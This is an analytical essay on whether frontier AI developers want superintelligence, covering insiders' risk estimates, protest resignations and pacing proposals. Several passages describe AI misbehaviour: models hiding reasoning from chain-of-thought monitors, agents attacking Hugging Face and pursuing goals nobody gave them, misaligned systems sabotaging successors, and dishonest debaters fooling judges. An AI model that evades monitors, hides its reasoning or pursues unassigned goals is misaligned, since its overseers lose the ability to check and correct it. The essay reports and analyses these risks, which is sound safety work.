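Of the people quoted in the press accounts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, objects most bluntly to the goal of building superintelligence. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he says that a superintelligence would be about as powerful as a god, that nobody knows how to control one, and that it must not be allowed to happen. His objection depends on the lack of control, so he might accept one that people could control. Ladish's complaint is about who is in charge. He says he left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight.

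Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and calls that figure "ridiculously high". He stays because he thinks his work directly reduces the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and thinks the companies could stop without waiting for one another. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

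### How to interpret a personal probability

Nanda's and Irving's figures are personal probabilities, meaning they express how confident each man is. Nobody measured them the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire. Such a number means very little unless the listener knows the event, the time frame and any conditions it refers to.

Statements by Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, show how much these details matter. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also gives about even odds, but for an AI takeover, assuming people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. There he is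 forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether it would do it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports two older figures from executives.

| Speaker | Event | By when | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Not stated | More than 10% |
| Nanda | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | Not stated | At least 10% |
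| Irving | Humanity goes extinct | Not stated | Not stated | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Not stated | People build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Christiano | AI could overthrow the government | Within a year | Nobody slows down | About 33% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | 25% |
| Musk | AI destroys humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 20% |

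Hubinger and Nanda gave only minimums, and Musk gave a maximum, so the last column is misleading on its own. Irving's figure there is five times Hubinger's, but Hubinger or Nanda might privately hold a figure close to Irving's.

The period can account for a large gap by itself. Suppose that someone puts the risk at exactly 10% in each decade. The chance of surviving *n* decades is then 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after

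n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

decades, or about 66 years. The same person could truthfully say "10%" about the next ten years and "a coin toss" about the rest of the century. The sum assumes a steady risk, though. If nearly all the danger comes in the few years when superintelligence first appears, and those years are close, extending the period adds very little.

Conditions and events matter just as much. Imagine a researcher who accepts Christiano's 50% chance of a takeover if the world builds AI as fast as it can, and thinks there is an even chance that the world will do so. If it is more careful, she puts the chance of a takeover at 20%. She also thinks that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, while the rest would leave people alive but powerless. Her overall chance of a takeover is

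0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

and her chance of extinction is half of that, 17.5%. Depending on how a reporter put the question, she could honestly answer 50%, 35% or 17.5%.

Events are unlikely to show who was right. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't prove Hubinger wrong, because his stated minimum allows almost a 90% chance of it. Forecasters are easier to judge when they have made many predictions about nearer events. If a good forecaster gives thirty events a one-in-three chance each, about ten should happen. But even near-term predictions can't be scored if they are vague. Parekh quotes Coxon as telling the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Coxon gave a date but no probability, and "out of control" could describe anything from another Hugging Face to the end of civilisation.

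Someone who says "a coin toss" may also mean "I have no idea". An interviewer can check by asking what would move their estimate to 30% or 70%, since someone with a worked-out view will usually have an answer.

### What keeps people quiet, and what makes them speak

Most AI staff promise to keep their employer's secrets, even after they leave. They can usually say they are frightened, but often can't describe the result that frightened them. This is one reason Axios, which takes the Anthropic warnings seriously, also calls them "impossible to validate".

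Non-disparagement agreements go further, because they forbid even criticism that reveals nothing secret. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong one, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused so that he would keep his right to criticise the company, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. After the report, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the agreement.

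Former OpenAI staff who kept quiet before May 2024 may therefore have done so because of a contract, and their silence is poor evidence that they were content. Silence since then is slightly better evidence, although people at other companies may have signed terms that nobody has reported.

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects some employees of large AI developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. The law mainly helps staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it doesn't cover posts on social media. A pretraining researcher who wants to warn the public still has little legal protection.

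Shares keep people quiet even without a legal agreement. Companies usually grant them on the condition that employees stay for a certain time before the shares vest, or become theirs outright. Coxon said that this period is six months at Anthropic, and he left two months short of it. He still owned shares in OpenAI. An employee with doubts has a reason to wait for the next vesting date, so the timing of a resignation may depend more on the vesting schedule than on anything happening at the company. Public share offerings could also affect when people resign. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and once staff can sell their shares, some will leave simply because they can afford to.

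Researchers who move to a competitor may feel free to criticise their old company, but the criticism also helps their new one, and they'll probably say less about the new one's faults. Anthropic, for example, was founded by OpenAI employees who left partly out of concern for safety, and it became another competitor in the race. One of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had felt that safety wasn't the priority when it counted, according to El Observador.

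Loyalty is harder to document, but it must matter to people who like their colleagues and think they are doing their best. It can also lead people to speak publicly. Hubinger and Marks defended a departing colleague under their own names while still employed, whereas most of the current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously.

### The departures nobody hears about

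El Observador lists 12 departures with public complaints, from the founding of Anthropic to Coxon's resignation. Ten were from OpenAI, counting the group that founded Anthropic as one departure, and two were from Anthropic. Eight happened in 2024 and none in 2025.

The list of 12 is useful but covers only two companies, so it leaves out Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. It includes Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI over a deal with the Pentagon and objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons. It omits OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever because his farewell message did not cite safety concerns, although Lichtenberg counts his exit as motivated by safety. Reasonable people will disagree about which departures count as protests.

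In the reasons El Observador quotes, only Kokotajlo and Coxon mention AGI or superintelligence, and only Coxon mentions a race. The others mostly complain about how a company treats safety or say they have lost confidence in its mission. The list is fairly good evidence that some insiders distrust their employers, but weak evidence that they reject superintelligence as a goal.

Protest departures are also a tiny part of all departures. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 16,000 people on LinkedIn in July 2026. A guess that a tenth of them leave in a year gives 1,600 departures. El Observador lists three protest departures for 2026, or about 0.2% of that total. This doesn't show that the other 99.8% left happily, or that those who stayed have no doubts. Journalists write about the researcher who calls the work a gamble with human lives, but they have no story about one who is content,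 or one who is terrified but gives family as her reason for leaving.

Coxon's case shows how easily a count can miss a protest resignation. He left OpenAI partly over safety, a few months before he left Anthropic. El Observador doesn't list the OpenAI departure as a protest, and it would have looked like an ordinary job change if he had not become famous at Anthropic.

A proper record would include every technical employee who leaves a frontier company, whatever the reason. It would list each person's role, length of service, next employer, any unvested shares they gave up, and any agreement that restricts what they can say. LinkedIn already shows some of this, but not why people left. To collect their reasons, an independent body could ask everyone who leaves the same few questions, promise them anonymity, and publish only totals. It would also have to ask a random sample of those who stay,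 because doubts about superintelligence explain departures only if they are more common among the people who leave. A second round a year later would give people who felt unable to be frank while looking for work another chance to answer.

Suppose that 1,600 people left in a year and three of them protested in public. If 160 told the survey in confidence that the danger of superintelligence was a main reason they left, the public protesters would be a small fraction of the people who left over it. If only four did, Coxon and the others who protested would be most of them. Nobody outside the companies can tell from the current evidence which case is closer to the truth.

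## What executives and companies say about the goal

Executives of frontier AI companies often explain their views in essays, interviews and posts, which are the easiest evidence to collect on whether superintelligence is the goal. These statements are also easy to misquote, because executives change their minds, adapt to their audience, and attach conditions that headline writers leave out.

### How to keep a record of statements

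A usable record has one row for each statement rather than one for each person, and each row is based on the original document or recording. For example, the transcript page for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) lists the date (10 March), Amodei's role and the setting, a talk about American leadership in AI for people interested in foreign policy. The row should also contain the speaker's exact words, any conditions he attached to them, and whether he later said something different.

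Papers on this subject sometimes give wrong dates and outdated job titles. Amadori and colleagues date *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, to 2023 and the *AI 2027* scenario to 2024, while Chan and colleagues date them to March and April 2025 respectively. Anyone using the earlier dates to trace how opinion developed would place the first work about two years too early. Amadori and colleagues, writing for a 2026 conference, also call Yann LeCun the chief AI scientist at Meta, but he had left to start his own company by the time the conference took place.

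Companies tell investors and the public different things. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing a share offering and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market at about the time Amodei told the public that AI had to slow down. Both messages may be sincere, but a record that included only one would give a poor idea of the company's plans.

Paraphrases of executives need to be listed separately from their own statements. For example, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence". That may be a fair interpretation, but in the passage concerned, from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says only that his strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

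### One line in and out of context

Journalists often quoted one sentence from *An Alien Mind*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). That sentence's row in the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | *An Alien Mind*, on OpenAI's website |
| Date | 6 September 2026 |
| Speaker and role | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Audience | The public |
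| Exact words | "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes |
| Conditions | Qualifies an argument for training smarter models quickly |
| Later statements | A paper on intelligence explosions, with 21 co-authors |

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the line near the top, where it sounds like a plea to slow down. In the original post, the line ends a passage about defence, in which Pachocki gives what he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says people will need them to secure infrastructure, stop rogue AI agents and invent new forms of protection. He then adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Someone could agree with the line and still want the next model as soon as OpenAI can train it safely.

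The headline has some basis, because Pachocki says elsewhere in the post that he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. But a careful reporter would quote those passages as the evidence for it.

Pachocki wrote the line six days before Amodei called for a slowdown and two days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it can't have been a response to either. Amodei links to Pachocki's post as evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development.

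### What each company says it wants

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Curi and colleagues report that it defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Pachocki's more recent post doesn't use the word "superintelligence" and lists three priorities: an automated AI researcher that works on alignment while people stay involved, the scientific and economic benefits of very intelligent machines, and a personal AGI for everyone.

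The automated researcher is the priority most likely to lead to superintelligence. Pachocki says OpenAI is working towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he isn't recommending that the field as a whole greatly accelerate research.

Anthropic's position is more conditional. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called humanity's coming encounter with powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable", but says it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. These statements are consistent if powerful AI is coming anyway but people can still choose whether to let it take over its own development. Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead. In a scenario for 2028, it warns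 that Chinese companies could catch up using American computing power, which would let authoritarian governments set the rules for AI.

Meta and Safe Superintelligence state the goal most directly. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wants to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. But the AI he described, which would help people reach their goals and be better friends, wouldn't necessarily have to exceed the best humans in almost every field. Ilya Sutskever and his two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with "one goal and one product". They promised to advance AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

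In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says he wants superintelligence that far exceeds people at particular problems, and rejects an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

Google DeepMind usually talks about AGI rather than superintelligence, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), a paper by its researchers, assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people. Musk said in 2023 that xAI's goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Amadori and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Musk for the view that superintelligence would quickly surpass all of humanity's combined intelligence, so he seems to expect superintelligence whether or not it is xAI's official aim.

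| Company | Place of superintelligence | Main benefits promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stated aim in 2025; not named in Pachocki's 2026 post | Faster science, new therapies, material abundance, a personal AGI |
| Anthropic | Expected, with limits on full recursive self-improvement | Cures for most major diseases, economic growth, a revival of democracy |
| Google DeepMind | Expected to follow AGI | Scientific discovery and better medicine |
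| Meta | Stated aim | Help with each person's own goals |
| xAI | Expected | Understanding the universe |
| Microsoft | Stated aim, within limits | Better medical care, clean energy, a personal assistant |
| Safe Superintelligence | Only aim | None described at its launch |

The evidence for the last five companies dates from 2023 to 2025, so it is a weaker guide to what they want now. Most of the promised benefits have not yet arrived. In an August 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei admitted that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and called this by far the most accurate criticism of them.

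LeCun argues that developers cannot reach AGI just by scaling up the current kind of AI. He doesn't oppose the goal, since his new company is trying to build more capable AI by a different method. The list of extinction estimates that Amadori and colleagues reproduce gives his as 0%. Connor Leahy objects to the goal itself, although he has run an AI company, Conjecture. Amadori and colleagues, two of whom worked at Conjecture, cite *The Compendium*, which Leahy co-wrote in 2024, for the prediction that superintelligence would end human civilisation. A survey that sorted people into "optimists" and "sceptics" would probably put LeCun and Leahy in the same group, even though LeCun thinks superintelligence is far away and Leahy thinks it is close enough to be an emergency.

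### Why executives began to call for a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians' slowness to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who needs a day to say hello. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he wanted governments to be able to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems. He was not yet asking companies to develop AI more slowly.

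Pachocki said in September that internal results, which outsiders can't check, led him to expect that progress could continue until AI increasingly drives its own development. He also explained why OpenAI can't be sure that such systems would behave well. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but how well this works depends on how well training covers the situations the model later encounters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits. Developers can also use examples of good behaviour to shape a model's character, but enough subsequent training on very difficult tasks can teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to suit the task.

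OpenAI's main safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning so that the model has no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki says the safeguard is getting weaker because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

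He concludes that no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He wants to direct automated research towards safety and to coordinate a slowdown when necessary. He would have auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce safety standards that companies must meet before they continue.

Amodei gave two reasons for his own change of mind on 12 September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

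His plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.
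3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei says the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger now, because researchers can learn much more from today's models. He gave this explanation in 2026, three years after the proposal. In his 2023 Senate testimony, as The American Conservative summarises it, he asked for testing, auditing and research on measurement,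 which is compatible with his later account but doesn't confirm it.

Amodei and Pachocki reach similar conclusions, but they differ on what safety research needs. Pachocki observes that past safety advances came out of general progress. For instance, researchers could monitor a chain of thought only after they had built models that reason in words. If that pattern continues, slower progress would also delay some safety work. Amodei thinks the existing models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so researchers mainly need time. One way to test these views would be to count how many of the next year's important safety results depend on the newest models.

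The American Conservative questions whether the evaluators would be independent. It says that METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The connection is a good argument for letting someone other than the companies choose the evaluators, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

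### The replies

Altman agreed on the day the essay appeared and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. A day later he wrote that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Amodei had said that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

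Musk first replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's proposal that companies improve their models more slowly. But Outlook India reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That comes close to rejecting the proposal, because a company could withhold every new model and still improve its models as fast as ever.

The Indian Express lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed on the need for a slower pace, but doesn't quote him. His row in the record should stay incomplete until someone finds his own words, especially since Musk's second statement changed how his first should be read. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors, wanted to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", and said a handful of organisations must not control it. Zuckerberg was less supportive. He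 implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Counting all five men as supporters of "pacing" would hide most of their disagreements. Altman wanted to begin without new laws, Musk expected research to continue at full speed, and Nadella wanted some things to go faster.

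### Where Amodei stood by November

In his second essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible. He also proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development.

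He had already said in September that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, so the new essay isn't a retreat. He has become firmer about recursive self-improvement. In September he wrote that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and in November he wanted the law to prevent the full version.

thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that the right choices can make the risks very small. This is the most important weakness in his position, because his case against stopping depends on that belief. If nobody can make superintelligence safe within the time available, building it carefully only delays the disaster. Amodei's promise to stop in that case would be more useful if he had said what evidence would change his mind.

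The speed limit may also be hard to verify. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building might be able to tell the difference, so the third step of Amodei's plan may depend on China accepting something like the first step.

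David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected in August to regulation he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune, he said it would leave models waiting for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

### What Pachocki and Clark both put their names to

The September paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It matters because senior people at two rival companies accepted the same text. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades sooner, and they describe three ways it could increase the danger.

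Society might have too little time to adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but viruses spread by themselves while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. Humans could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee AI research, and a badly aligned system might then sabotage the training of its successors. Finally, a government or company with a modest lead might turn it into a decisive one and escape the checks on its power. Rivals who expected this might threaten to attack first.

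The paper calls on policymakers to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. It also mentions tools for verifying agreements and limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period. But it says policymakers "should consider" these measures, so it isn't evidence that Pachocki or Clark supports any one of them. It also warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite.

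The paper doesn't say whether anyone should build superintelligence. It mentions both the downsides of delayed progress and the possibility of forgoing certain capabilities. An executive's signature doesn't make the paper company policy, and most of the other authors work at universities or research institutes.

### Counting goals in public documents

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used public documents to identify 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. It recorded details of each project, including its type of institution, size, military connections, stated goals and work on safety. The most common goals were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge. Companies tended to state the goal of benefiting humanity and to do some safety work, while academic projects tended to state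 the goal of advancing knowledge and to do little safety work. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

The rise from 45 projects to 72 doesn't by itself show that the field grew, because a second search usually finds projects that the first one missed. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. Their categories would do little to distinguish the large companies today, because nearly all of them say they want to benefit humanity, including those that disagree about whether to build superintelligence, how to limit it and who should control it.

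Amadori and colleagues use categories that distinguish people's views better. Besides the dominance doctrine, they describe an extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. They don't explain how they chose the statements or say how many experts hold each view, so the paper can't show which doctrine is most common.

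The paper's 101 references give some idea of whose statements it drew on. They include six items each by Altman, Amodei and LeCun, one by Musk, and none by Hassabis or Zuckerberg. People who publish a lot therefore count for more, and the head of a major company can be almost absent because he published less or because the researchers didn't look for his statements.

The categories also overlap. Amadori and colleagues cite one essay by Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as an example of both the dominance and the replacement doctrines, and they give his estimate of the risk of catastrophe in their discussion of the extinction doctrine. They acknowledge that many people don't fit neatly into the categories. Classifying each statement separately would reduce the problem. Coders could record whether the speaker treats superintelligence as an aim, an expected result, something to limit or something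 to reject. They could choose more than one answer, or "not addressed". The September posts by Altman and Musk would mostly be coded as "not addressed", because both men were discussing speed.

Even good coding of company statements misses a lot. A search for "superintelligence" would miss Pachocki's post, although he writes at length about machines smarter than people. Coders may also record "we will slow down" without the condition that follows it. Most importantly, they can only work with what a company publishes, which may not include its plans for models it never releases.

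## What answers about racing do and do not say

By the autumn of 2026, several executives had spoken in favour of slowing down, and more than a thousand employees had asked for the means to do so. About a third of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey had preferred slower progress. These views can't be combined to show that AI developers want to slow down, because these people were answering different questions, and someone can honestly say yes to one and no to another.

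### Five questions in one

"Do developers want to slow down?" could mean any of these questions.

| Question | What existing evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Is the race dangerous? | Some insiders clearly think so, but nobody knows what share |
| Should every company slow down now? | About a third of AI researchers preferred slower progress in late 2024; insiders' views are unmeasured |
| Should the means to slow down exist? | At least 1,134 people, nearly all insiders, said yes in July 2026 |
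| Would you slow down if your rivals did? | A few executives have said yes in general terms |
| Would you slow down alone? | Hardly anyone has answered |

The AI Impacts question was about a scenario in which every project changes speed together, so it covers only the second of these questions. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* answered the third. No published survey seems to have asked staff at frontier companies the fourth or fifth.

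OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise related to the fourth question. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and help it instead. This would end a race by letting another developer win, rather than by developers slowing down together. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

News reports often leave it unclear which question a source was answering. *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying the Axios report of November 2026, mentions people who argue that the companies should stop developing the latest AI immediately. They may have meant that all the companies should stop together, or that their own company should stop whatever its rivals did. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Reuters, is more precise,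 reporting that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down.

Commentators tend to answer the fifth question as if everyone held the same view. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes a trap in which nobody believes they can stop unilaterally. Kim writes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that no one wants to be the first to ease up. This may be true of most executives, but at least one former insider, Geoffrey Irving, thinks the companies could stop on their own.

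### Two companies and three orders of preference

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, can each race or slow down. Alder's chief executive ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). She might rank them in any of three ways.

| Outcome | Dilemma | Assurance | Restraint pays anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder races, Birch slows | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
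| Alder slows, Birch races | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the dilemma, she most wants to win. Racing gets her 4 instead of 3 if Birch slows, and 2 instead of 1 if Birch races, so she races whatever Birch does. If Birch's chief executive ranks the outcomes the same way, both companies race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing.

With the assurance order, she would rather both companies slow down than win the race. She slows if she expects Birch to slow (4 instead of 3) and races if she expects Birch to race (2 instead of 1). The companies can settle into both slowing or both racing, depending on what each expects of the other.

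With the third order, she does better by slowing down whatever Birch does (4 instead of 2, or 3 instead of 1). She might think one company racing is less dangerous than two, and might not want to run the company that causes the disaster.

The three cases call for different remedies, but in each she could truthfully tell a reporter, "This race frightens me, and we would be better off if both companies slowed down." She prefers both slowing to both racing by 3 to 2, 4 to 2 or 4 to 1.

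In the dilemma, proof that Birch has slowed down doesn't persuade a chief executive to do the same, because it only shows her that she can win the prize by racing. Someone has to make racing worse for her than slowing down, for example a government that can fine her company or halt its training runs. How well this works depends on how easily the government can act. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve each case for halting training. The government would then have to convince a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work. An order to halt training would expire after 45 days. These limits would protect companies from a government with a grudge, but they would also give a chief executive with the dilemma order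 little reason to fear a halt.

In the assurance case, she needs only good reason to believe that Birch will slow down. How good depends on how badly she would suffer if she were wrong. Let *p* be the chance, in her view, that Birch slows, and treat the ranks as amounts. Slowing is then better for her if

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above one half. But if slowing alone would ruin her company, and she values it at −10 instead of 1, *p* has to be above 12/13, or about 92%. Reporter.gr describes deep distrust between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Two executives who both sincerely wanted to slow down together, but who each saw an 80% chance that the other would keep his word, would both race in this second version. Inspections could help them by raising *p*, even without any penalties.

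With the third order, she can stop without a treaty or inspectors. If she keeps racing anyway, something other than her own judgment of the danger is driving her, such as pressure from her investors.

An interviewer can tell these cases apart with the last two questions in the first table. The interviewer could ask her, "If you were certain that your rivals had slowed down, would you?" If she says no, she has the dilemma order. If she says yes, the interviewer can ask whether she would slow down even if they hadn't. Amodei and Altman have talked as if they have the assurance order. But an executive with the dilemma order would have good reason to talk the same way, since it might persuade a rival to slow down.

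The two companies may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose Alder has the assurance order, so it prefers to slow down if Birch does and to race if Birch races. If Birch has the dilemma order, it races whatever Alder does, so Alder races too, and outsiders see two companies behaving identically. If Birch has the third order, it slows down whatever Alder does, and Alder can slow down too.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. Even with the dilemma order, Alder's chief executive might hold back, knowing that if she cheats, Birch will start racing again and never stop. By cheating, she would gain one point now (4 instead of 3) but lose one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). The threat works only if she thinks, each time, that there is at least an even chance of another round. An intelligence explosion might end the contest in a single round by putting one company too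 far ahead to catch. That worry came up in six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and if it is right, companies can't rely on the threat of retaliation to prevent cheating.

### Why people who fear the race take part

Insiders who fear the race give several reasons for staying in it. The most common is probably that a less careful company would otherwise lead, which Jacob Coxon said was the prevailing view at Anthropic. The argument is serious because somebody's safety standards will apply to the first superintelligence. But joining a race also speeds it up. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when a careful company wins and 20% when a careless one does, a careful company with an even chance of winning cuts the risk from 20% to 15% by taking part. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total returns to 20% and the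 benefit is lost. Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead accelerates the field. Staff at several companies may also believe that theirs is the careful one, in which case some of them are wrong.

Safety researchers often add that they need access to the best models, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one. Irving replied in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that no company has a superintelligence to study, so even the best current models may be a poor guide to one. Theory and small, well-designed experiments can reveal some problems earlier.

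Irving's best example is an experiment that needed no AI. Researchers had proposed that AI systems could check each other's work by debating it in front of a human judge. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested this by having people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by making a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says nobody has a good solution yet. But the experiment took place at an AI company, and he expects to need the companies' help to test some ideas on a larger scale. His example therefore shows only that some important safety work can happen outside AI companies.

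Others stay for the influence. Paul Christiano, for example, now sits on OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting that, without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Few outsiders could raise that fear so directly with OpenAI's leaders. But the fear of losing influence can also keep people quiet. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a 2024 report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that many of the insiders who shared concerns expected to lose their say in key decisions if they blew the whistle. Because there is always another decision ahead, people who reason this way may keep protecting their influence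 and never use it.

Irving thinks governments offer a better kind of influence. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He says that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, and that foreign officials took research by independent groups such as METR more seriously when the institute presented it alongside its own.

The benefits of superintelligence are another reason to hurry. Irving himself expects that a well-aligned one would solve ageing, and about 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would immediately prevent all of these deaths. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or roughly 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who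 puts that chance at 10% should favour the delay if they think it could remove more than about a fourteenth of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should want to go faster. So two people who care equally about curing disease can disagree about whether to delay because they estimate the risk differently.

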